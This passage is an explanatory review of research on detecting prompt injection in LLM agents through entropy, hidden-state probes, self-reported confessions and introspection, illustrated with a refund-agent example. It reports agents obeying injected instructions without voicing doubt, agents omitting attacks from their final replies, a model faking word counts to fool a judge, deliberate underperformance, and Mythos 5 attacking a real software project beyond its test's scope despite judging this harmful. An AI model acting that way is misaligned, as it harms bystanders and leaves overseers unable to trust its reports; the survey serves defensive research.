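Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend in entropy carries the signal and the average does not. The first two rows support this at the middle layer. But in their appendix, average entropy at the final layer did almost as well as the middle-layer trend on Llama and Qwen. A safer conclusion is that averages are unreliable across models. Another measure of the trend, based on the rank order of the entropies, was weaker but more consistent, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three models.

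The study also shows less about jailbreaks than its title suggests. The score separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but the team did not check whether any prompt got a harmful answer, so the study does not show whether the score detects successful attacks. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so a conflict between compliance and refusal is unlikely to explain the result. A simpler explanation might be the topic, wording or length of the prompts. The team leaves comparisons with detectors based on those features to future work.

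The borderline prompts support this suspicion. All three AUROCs were below 0.5, which means the measure tended to rate these harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They included a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. Nikolenko and colleagues accept that the score reflects how a prompt is built and not whether it is harmful, but they expect borderline prompts to be rare in normal use. How rare they are depends on the business. A refund agent will regularly hear from customers who want to know how a thief used their card, and these emails may look much like the ones the shop wants to stop.

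*TERM* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that tracks the entropy of a model's attention as it generates text. The defence had a similar problem, because the entropy fluctuated on harmless prompts as well as on jailbreaks. The paper warns against treating a fluctuation as proof of harm. The defence uses the entropy to decide how strongly to intervene in the model's processing, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal.

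## Does a hijacked agent hesitate, or tell the user?

When small open models follow an injected instruction, they usually do so at the next step, and their text seldom shows doubt. Their token entropy is higher than in clean runs, but the difference appears later, often after the harmful action. Entropy does help catch wrong tool calls, whether or not an attacker caused them. Classifiers that use a model's internal activations can detect injected text before the agent acts, although the usual tests exaggerate how well they work.

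### Where the injection enters

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its task, writes some reasoning, and calls a tool by writing out the tool's name and inputs. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply instead of another call. At the shop, the agent might open the customer's email, look up the order, pay the refund, and then report what it did. An indirect injection arrives with the email, before the agent looks up the order or pays anything. A gate has to act after the model writes the payment call and before the application runs it.

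Most of the studies in this section use *AgentDojo*, a test environment from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four applications (banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking) with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same application gives 629 test cases. The environment puts the injected text where one of the agent's tools will return it, for example in a file or an email. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model to judge the results because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

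### Compliance at the next step

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models through AgentDojo's banking tasks. Each model faced 576 scenarios, which combined 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four kinds of injection. They counted a run as hijacked if the injected text led the agent to call the tool the attacker wanted. They then searched the reasoning in the hijacked runs for set phrases, counting words like "suspicious" as resistance and words like "maybe" as uncertainty.

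| Model | Runs hijacked | Malicious call at the next step | No doubt or resistance in the reasoning | Resistance in the reasoning | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 97% | 98% | 66% | 6% | 0.345 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 97% | 100% | 61% | 9% | 0.136 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 100% | 83% | 7% | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 95% | 85% | 6% | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 99% | 80% | 4% | 0.194 |
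| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 92% | 30% | 5% | 0.373 |
| GLM-4-9B | 100% | 89% | 68% | 6% | 0.195 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 100% | 88% | 7% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 91% | 57% | 8% | 0.226 |

Every column after the first covers only hijacked runs. Qwen-2.5-14B objected in 6.2% of them and then complied anyway. In about 66% it showed no hesitation. In roughly 11% it described the malicious action in its reasoning as part of the user's task, and the paper's appendix seems to include these cases in the 66%.

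Llama 3 8B used far more hedging words than the other models, but the team did not run the same search on clean runs, so hedging may not distinguish its hijacked runs from its clean ones. If Llama hedges just as often when it pays an ordinary bill, a gate that looks for hedging words would hold back most of its legitimate work.

Searching for set phrases can also miss doubts that a model expresses in other words. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read what Qwen3-8B wrote and did on 634 occasions when it had just received an injection. The reasoning didn't consider the risk in 31% of cases. In 47% it recognised the risk but the agent didn't respond safely, and in 22% it recognised the risk and the agent acted accordingly. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 6%, because they include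 attacks that failed and cover only cases that another detector had already flagged. Still, they suggest that a second model reading the reasoning would find many more warnings than a keyword search. When both the reasoning and the action were defensive, the attack went on to fail 93% of the time. But fewer than half of the failed attacks met with such a response, so its absence is much weaker evidence that an attack will succeed.

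Other researchers have found much lower hijack rates. Dong and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but with a different set of attacks, and found that 43% of the injections that reached the agent succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, in a public competition with 464 participants and 13 larger models. They count single attempts by people of varying skill and use a stricter definition of success, so some of the difference comes from the method.

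Zhu and colleagues may also have counted too many runs as hijacked. Qwen-2.5-14B made the malicious call at the next step in 98% of its hijacked runs, yet its first action after the injection differed from that of a clean run in only 35%. Both figures can be right if the clean run often called the same tool, as it would when the user also wanted to pay someone. The paper's definitions leave open whether the team compared only the names of the tools or also the recipients. If it compared only the names, some of the "hijacks" may have been the user's own payments.

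### A warning that comes after the payment

Zhu and colleagues also compared entropy in hijacked and clean runs of three models and found it clearly higher in the hijacked runs. They describe this as latent hesitation, which does not show in the agent's words. Developers who can read token probabilities could use this signal if it came in time.

It mostly does not. Hijacked and clean runs started with similar probabilities and diverged as the task went on, with the hijacked runs becoming more varied and taking longer to finish. But in 89% to 100% of hijacked runs, the agent made the malicious call at the step right after it read the injected text. Suppose the refund agent reads a poisoned email at its second step and pays the attacker at its third. If entropy rises only at the fifth step, the shop can try to recall the payment, but the approval gate has already let it through. For an action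 that can't be reversed, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, the late warning only helps with the investigation.

The call itself might look confident for the same reason a planted false answer can. If the injection names an account and an amount, the agent only has to copy them. The later rise in uncertainty could come from the agent returning to the user's task with two conflicting sets of instructions in its context. Run length could also explain part of the rise, since longer runs may involve harder tasks.

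Entropy also varies so much between models that no single threshold would suit them all. In hijacked runs it averaged 0.345 for Qwen-2.5-14B, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 89% and 11%. For Gemma 3 12B it averaged 0.034, equivalent to about 99.5% and 0.5%, even though the injections hijacked Gemma in all 576 scenarios. Zhu and colleagues do not report an AUROC for entropy, so we cannot tell from their results how many malicious calls a gate would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

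### Wrong calls, with or without an attacker

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) did the most direct test of entropy at the moment of the tool call, in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* They ran three open models on all four AgentDojo applications, without an attack and under three kinds of attack. They counted a step as wrong if the agent's tool calls did not match the benchmark's reference calls, including the choice of tool, its inputs and the order. They then measured how well several signals ranked wrong calls above right ones. For sample agreement, they generated each step four times and compared the calls. The table gives the AUROCs.

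| Model | Signal | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entropy | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sample agreement | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden-state probe | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Entropy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sample agreement | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
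| Qwen2.5-14B | Hidden-state probe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Entropy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Sample agreement | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Hidden-state probe | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Entropy predicted wrong tool calls fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.82, and an attack hardly changed this. This is useful for a shop that wants to catch misread dates even during an attack. But these figures don't show that entropy can distinguish an agent under attack from one making an ordinary mistake, and an injection that leaves the tool call unchanged would count as a correct answer.

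The figures do not even show that entropy catches the wrong calls that an attacker caused. If a share $h$ of the wrong calls come from hijacking, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-h)\,A_{\text{mistake}} + h\,A_{\text{hijack}}$$

Here $A_{\text{mistake}}$ is the chance that entropy is higher for an ordinary mistake than for a correct call, and $A_{\text{hijack}}$ is the same chance for a hijacked call. Suppose $A_{\text{mistake}}$ is 0.80 and $A_{\text{hijack}}$ is 0.50, which is no better than guessing. If one wrong call in ten comes from hijacking, the overall AUROC is $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.77$. Bhandari and Lingthep do not separate the two kinds of error, so entropy could be no better than guessing on hijacked calls in their results too.

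This comparison also leaves out 311 steps where the agent should have called a tool but didn't, because without a call there are no tokens to score. If an injected sentence caused the refund agent to ignore a legitimate claim, a gate on the entropy of tool calls would have nothing to measure.

### Reading the hidden states

A hidden-state probe uses information that the output may not reveal. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

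$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The probe adds little computation because the model computes $\mathbf{h}$ anyway. It estimates whatever its training labels describe, which can be the presence of an attack, rather than measuring the model's uncertainty.

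Zhu and colleagues trained probes to separate hijacked runs from clean ones and got AUROCs of at least 0.98 for eight of their nine models. The probes worked better just after the tool result arrived than when the agent was committing to its next call. On Qwen3-14B, at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean runs, the early probe detected 97% of hijacked runs and the late probe detected 53%.

Dong and colleagues used a stricter test on eight models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). They trained each probe on two AgentDojo applications and tested it on the other two, using attacks and system instructions that were not in its training data. AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. The signal was strongest just before the agent began to write and weaker once it had written a tool call. A gate could therefore use the signal before any payment, when entropy was least informative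 in Zhu and colleagues' runs.

These probes mostly detect whether the agent has read an injection, not whether it will obey it. When the team trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would succeed, AUROC fell from about 0.97 to between 0.83 and 0.89. This is a minor drawback for the shop, which would want to inspect any email containing an injection.

A probe's warning can also help the agent. Dong and colleagues inserted a short reminder about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning when the probe fired. On a set of difficult cases, this cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47% to 3%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In some of the remaining failures, the agent called the tool to carry out the injected task even though it had correctly concluded in its reasoning that it should ignore that task.

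Developers who use a commercial model have no access to its hidden states, but they may be able to use another model's instead. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the transcripts of other models' runs, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states did about as well as the probes on the models that had produced the transcripts. A developer could run a small open model alongside a commercial agent purely as a detector.

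### What a near-perfect score can hide

A probe learns any difference between its two groups of examples, and an attack usually changes more than one thing. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examined a probe on an agent that reads screenshots of websites. The probe separated steps with a malicious banner from ordinary steps almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). The researchers then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, font and colour. The probe scored the gibberish about as highly as the real attack (AUROC 0.489, about chance). It distinguished the attack easily from a blank banner (0.99) and moderately well from a harmless instruction (0.72). It seems to have responded mainly to a banner with text in it.

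For injections in ordinary text, a classifier that used only four numbers about the step and the length of the prompt scored a perfect 1.000, while the probe scored 0.71 to 0.77. The classifier was bound to score perfectly because one of its numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, and an injection always adds text. The study tested one 7-billion-parameter model on only 20 test runs, and Li and colleagues present the result as a caution, not as proof that probes ignore meaning.

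Dong and colleagues respond that larger training sets narrow the gap between a probe's results on familiar and unfamiliar settings, which they take as a sign that it relies less on such shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that this check cannot reveal a shortcut present in both the training and test data. In every AgentDojo application, injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool result longer. Using only seven numbers about position and length, with no access to the model, gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test.

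Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with harmless cases at the same point of the same task. They trained one set of probes using Dong and colleagues' method. For a second set, they added matched harmless examples to the training data and used a slightly different linear classifier. The table shows the median alarm rate for each type of probe across six open models, with each probe at its default threshold.

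| What the agent has just read | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched data, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tool result without an injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
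| The attacker's request as plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe did very well in the usual test but would have been unusable as a gate, because it flagged nine out of ten texts containing harmless instructions. Customers' emails are full of these, such as a request to leave a parcel with a neighbour. Better training data removed most of the false alarms, which shows that the original training examples were largely at fault. The improved probe also ranked real attacks above their clean versions more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.87 in familiar applications. But in new applications it missed 42% of the attacks that came as plain text.

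Such probes are more practical as a first filter, with a slower, more compute-intensive check for whatever they flag. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. With its threshold set on normal traffic, their improved probe flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications and 82% in new ones.

The probe that Bhandari and Lingthep tested failed in a different way. They trained it to predict wrong tool calls, using only runs without an attack. On Qwen2.5-14B it was about as good as the other signals in three of the four conditions, but under the system-override attack its AUROC fell to 0.43, meaning it rated a right call as riskier than a wrong one more often than not. Entropy's AUROC stayed at 0.76 under the same attack. Bhandari and Lingthep could not explain the reversal.

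This result doesn't contradict the high scores in the injection studies, because the probe was trained to detect errors, on data that contained no attacks. The choice of layer may also have hurt its performance. Bhandari and Lingthep read only the last layer, whereas *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that probes on middle layers can recognise kinds of tool-call error that were not in their training data. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the best layer for detecting injections ranged from the second of 32 in one model to the 92nd of 93 in another. A developer would have to find the right layer for each model and check the probe again under conditions its training did not cover.

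### The final reply

Dziemian and colleagues warn that a user who sees only the agent's final reply may find no mention of a successful injection. An agent may also fail to mention an injection it didn't follow, so silence doesn't show that an attack succeeded. In one case from *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an agent running Claude Haiku was auditing a system when it read an injected instruction to change access permissions. It left the permissions alone, then told the user that the audit was complete and that nothing needed immediate action, without mentioning the attempted attack.

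An ordinary-looking reply is therefore poor evidence of whether the agent was hijacked, and the shop would do better to check what the agent did. AgentDojo inspects the accounts to determine whether an attack succeeded, regardless of what the agent says about its work. The shop could likewise compare the card that received each refund with the card used to pay for the order.

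## If asked outright, will a model report that it was manipulated?

When the shop asks the refund agent how sure it is, the agent answers about the refund. The shop could instead ask whether the agent followed the shop's instructions and whether anything interfered. Even a hijacked agent that states high confidence might then report that its task came from a customer's email. Agents rarely volunteer this, but an application can ask with one extra query.

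A model can also be manipulated while following its instructions. An agent that makes a payment because an email contains a forged policy update may have followed every instruction it knows of, and could truthfully say so if asked.

### What a true answer requires

To report an attack, the agent must notice the interference, represent it as interference, and be disposed to say so. The chance of a true report is therefore a product:

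$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{recognise} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{say} \mid \text{recognise})$$

If each of these is 80%, the agent reports only 51% of attacks, and an attacker needs to defeat just one of them.

A plausible falsehood, such as a wrong purchase date in a customer's email, can go unnoticed because the agent treats it like any other fact. An agent that reads and acts on a forged policy update can describe it afterwards, but as one of the shop's rules. Some of the hijacked agents that Zhu and colleagues studied made a similar mistake. An attacker can also try to stop the agent from reporting the manipulation. The injected text is usually still in the conversation when the shop asks its question, so it can include instructions about how to reply.

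An agent could discover an attack by rereading the conversation, as an outside reader would, or by drawing on internal states that the text doesn't show. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts only the second as introspection. By his criteria, the report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not be something the model could infer from its own output. The model must also have registered the state internally before reporting it. A model that realises it has been jailbroken because its earlier replies look odd doesn't meet these criteria. Its report could still help the shop, but a second model that never acted on the email could reread the conversation just as well.

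### A second answer, rewarded only for honesty

Developers can train models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a "confession" on request, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

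During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward from cheating and also gets the reward for honesty. The method doesn't need labels showing which answers broke the rules, because the reward model scores the confession using the evidence the confession presents.

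The reward model can be fooled, so why wouldn't the model learn to lie in its confessions too? Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn this reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. Training on the main reward then favours the trick. But admitting to the trick is easy, since the model can point to the offending code. If $q$ is the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and $f$ is the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty pays whenever

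$$q > f.$$

Even if a denial works half the time, an admission that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns more.

OpenAI found support for this in an experiment that trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with the required word count, such as "(12)", whether or not they had that many words. Its true accuracy fell while its apparent accuracy rose. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, and the model eventually admitted almost every violation.

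The argument is weaker for attacks that the judge can't recognise either. If the judge also mistakes the forged policy update for a real one, it will accept a report of full compliance almost every time. An accurate report might even score worse, because it would look like an error. Training would then not favour accurate reports.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on twelve evaluations. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the work, these covered instruction following, jailbreak resistance, factual accuracy, and the impossible task of writing a script that takes essentially no time to run. In eleven of the twelve, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour.

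OpenAI's headline figure is that the model misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of cases, averaged across the evaluations. OpenAI calls these false negatives, but 4.4% is a share of all answers, not just of the bad ones. If half of the answers were bad, the model would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour. If a tenth were bad, it would have failed to confess to 44%. At a company where one email in a hundred carries an attack, this measure could never exceed 1%, even if the agent never confessed.

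The results of the five hallucination evaluations, which tested whether the model invents facts, allow a more useful calculation:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 7.6% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The summary's figure of 2.9% should be 7.6%, because otherwise the four shares don't add up to 100%. Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025) gives 7.6%, and reports 2.9% for a different set of tests, on scheming. With the corrected figure, the model confessed to 84% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to 21% of the answers that contained none, and about one confession in five was a false alarm. OpenAI designed the evaluations to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

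These results make a good case for self-report. It takes one extra query and requires no access to token probabilities or hidden states. Unlike an entropy score, it can show an employee which instruction the agent broke. Training improves it, even with an imperfect judge, and OpenAI found that it still worked when the model answered without writing out its reasoning first.

### When the model does not know

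When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused, according to OpenAI. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring for anyone worried that models deliberately lie about their conduct, but much less so for security, because many attacks work by confusing the model. If a jailbreak convinces a model that a dangerous request comes from an authorised safety tester, or an email convinces the refund agent that the shop's rules have changed, the model won't think it has anything to confess.

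The confession also depends on what the application asks. As Barak and colleagues put it, a model might answer honestly about the problems a developer asks about but not about those the developer never thought of. An agent asked whether it followed its instructions might never mention that some of them arrived by email. The shop would do better to ask the agent to list every instruction it acted on and where each came from, though an agent that has misjudged a source may repeat the error in its list.

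Their follow-up, published in January 2026, compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model behaved well, training changed little because the untrained model's reports were already mostly accurate. When it misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, in which the model might deliberately answer badly because a rule barred deploying models that scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. A refund agent could similarly admit that it paid the wrong card without mentioning the emailed instruction to do so.

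The team also tested whether confessions help a second model monitor the first. Some of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes improved its results. Barak and colleagues consider these tests a poor match for confessions, which are meant to report wrongdoing. The tests still resemble the problem a shop faces, because detecting manipulation requires knowing whether an email influenced the agent.

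*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes. This also made them more likely to reveal hidden goals that researchers had given them in their instructions, along with strong orders to keep those goals secret. The result suggests that training can partly overcome an order to stay silent. The paper cautions that the method works only if the model can put its goal into words, and that an instruction is a fairly weak incentive for secrecy. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that stay switched off during the model's main work, so the training can't change how the model does that work.

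*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour could make confessions less effective. If developers penalise the misconduct a model confesses to, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by confessing less, and the penalty alone doesn't determine which it learns.

### Can a model tell its own words from inserted ones?

Introspection might reveal interference that doesn't appear in the text of the conversation. Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern for a concept, such as "dust", to a model's internal activations, then asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

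A model can also detect such interference without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal layers showed clear signs of detection that faded near the output. When the team gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its rate of reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The text around a question can therefore determine whether the model reports what it has detected.

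*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could detect that something had been injected without being able to identify it, and tended to guess a common, concrete concept. If an agent reports interference, the shop could investigate without trusting the agent's explanation.

An email sender can't edit a model's activations. Experiments with prefills come somewhat closer to a real attack because they use text. A prefill is text that someone else writes into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had produced it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used everyday choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings of the question. They inserted text that argued for the other option, then asked the model whether anyone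 had inserted part of its earlier output.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the text appeared, and never flagged its own text. When asked a more thorough question, it detected 95% of the prefills inserted into its reasoning. But it often returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Across models, the ability to detect a prefill was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with the tendency to resist it. A model may therefore resist manipulation without reporting it, or report it after complying.

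In a separate test, 14 models almost never mentioned a replaced turn when simply asked to continue the conversation. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. On longer programming tasks, some models were more likely to recognise their work as their own when it had succeeded, so an agent's claim that an action wasn't its own may only mean that the action went badly. Opus 4.6 disowned even most of its successful work.

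### Why an injected action can feel like the model's own

Opus 4.1 seems to recognise a prefill by checking its output against what it had been about to write. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, the model afterwards called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

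*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 70B checks whether the text of its answer matches what it planned to write. When asked to think of a food and describe it, the model chooses one before it writes the first word. If the researchers prefilled the start of its answer with text about haggis, the model usually reported the prefill when asked. They then replaced its stored record of the question with the record of a question about haggis, so that the text matched the apparent plan. Across five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill was between 56% and 99% before the replacement. Afterward, it was 16% for one topic and below 1% for the other four. The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model compares the text with its plan only when someone asks.

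A prompt injection would probably pass this check. The agent reads the malicious email before it writes the payment call, so by then it may already intend to pay the attacker. The call would then match its plan, and the agent could truthfully report that the action was its own. This is an inference, since G. and Lindsey used short chats and did not test agents that read emails or tool results.

The study also offers evidence on whether self-reports add information beyond token probabilities. The tested models had three to four times lower entropy when reading their own text than when reading other text, and their reports could have relied on this difference. But when the researchers changed only the internal directions associated with entropy and surprise, Llama's answer stayed the same. Changing everything except those directions reproduced the full effect. At least in this model, entropy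 and the answer to a direct question are separate signals, so an application with access to both could get useful information from each.

The shop could put its question to the agent that acted or to another model. Barak and colleagues favour the same model because it can draw on internal states from when it produced the answer, but they had not yet measured how much this helps. However, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten frontier models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The bias was strongest for actions they had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. The shop could avoid some of this leniency by showing the email and the proposed payment to a model in a new conversation, but it would lose any benefit from introspection.

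### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A model can also give the right answer when asked and still do the wrong thing. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real harm resulted. Nobody had manipulated the model, so the case concerns whether a model's conduct follows its judgement, not whether it can detect an attacker.

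Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. In separate runs, they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. With about four edits, the model, when asked, said more often than not that attacking was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

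A shop therefore can't predict whether an agent will pay a stranger by asking it in advance whether that would be wrong. But a gate could ask the question in a separate query before each payment and block the payment if the model objects. In the simulations, such a gate would have stopped many of the attacks, because the model often judged correctly even when it acted wrongly. The gate would have been less reliable in the original incident, because without the added evidence Mythos 5 usually did not call the attack both harmful and out of scope. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the attack go ahead.

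## Can an attacker raise or lower the signal?

The attacks described so far mostly targeted the model's answer or action, and any change in confidence was a side effect. An attacker who knows about the gate can target the confidence directly. Researchers have lowered several models' stated confidence by changing a few words in a question. With full access to a model, they have also raised its confidence in wrong answers without changing the answers.

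An attacker who raises the model's reported confidence can get a bad answer past the confidence check. Lowering it makes valid refunds wait for an employee, and enough of them at once can leave reviewers too busy to look closely at anything. Which change helps an attacker depends on what part of the system they control.

| Who acts | What they control | Why raise confidence | Why lower confidence |
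|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Their own questions and uploads | To get a refund that isn't due | To flood the reviewers |
| The author of text the model reads | An email, web page or stored document | To get an injected action past the gate | To hold up or hide other people's cases |
| The supplier of the model | The model itself | To let chosen cases through | To make the model useless on chosen cases |
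| The operator of the service | The instructions, the threshold and the choice of model | To save on reviews | To refuse chosen people and blame caution |

### The user

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far small changes to a question can lower stated confidence. Their main models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, are now old. The questions came from three sets, which cover medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). They asked for confidence in four ways:

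- The model gave an answer and a percentage straight away.
- The model reasoned first, then gave both.
- The model gave a percentage for each step of its reasoning as well as for the answer, and the team combined them.
- The model reasoned and answered three times, and the team averaged the percentages.

An automatic search then tried small edits to the question to lower the percentage, and used a similarity score to reject any that changed the meaning too much. The table shows two of the four kinds of edit. The figures for the main models are averages over both models, all three question sets and all four ways of asking.

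| Models | Edits | Questions where confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 29% | 19 points | 22% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 43% | 18 points | 42% | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 33% | 13 points | 27% | 62% |
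| GPT-4o | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 47% | 12 points | 25% | 58% |

A fall of 18 points would lower confidence in a refund from 95% to 77%, well below the shop's threshold. But most questions in the main tests were unaffected, so the overall average fell by only 6 to 8 points. Asking for a percentage at each step was the most vulnerable method, perhaps because it produced lower confidence to begin with.

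The edits often changed the answer as well as the confidence, so they did not isolate the effect on confidence. The paper reports that up to 100% of right answers changed, but that figure can come from very few cases. In one of the settings where every right answer changed, the model's other results are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests it started with only about seven right answers.

Stated confidence was much steadier when changes to the input weren't designed to move it. Obadinma and Zhu also tested film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%, yet average confidence fell by at most 5 points across both models. Even deleting most of the words in a question changed average confidence by less than 15 points. Xia and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence stays fairly stable when only the wording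 of the prompt changes. This stability does little to protect the shop, because an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can get one without setting off the warning.

Asking the model to change its confidence worked better than searching for edits. When Obadinma and Zhu added a plain request for low confidence to each question, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell from 95% to 32%. Requests for high confidence raised the average by only about 7 points where they worked, because the models were already near the top of the scale. The effect was much larger where confidence started low. When GPT-3.5 gave a percentage at each step, one such request raised its confidence from 69% to 97%.

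Obadinma and Zhu searched only for attacks that lower confidence, and they argue that attacks that raise it have less room to change the score. That is true of the average score, but a gate compares each score with a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, an attacker only has to raise the model's confidence in a wrong refund from 85% to 90% for it to go out automatically.

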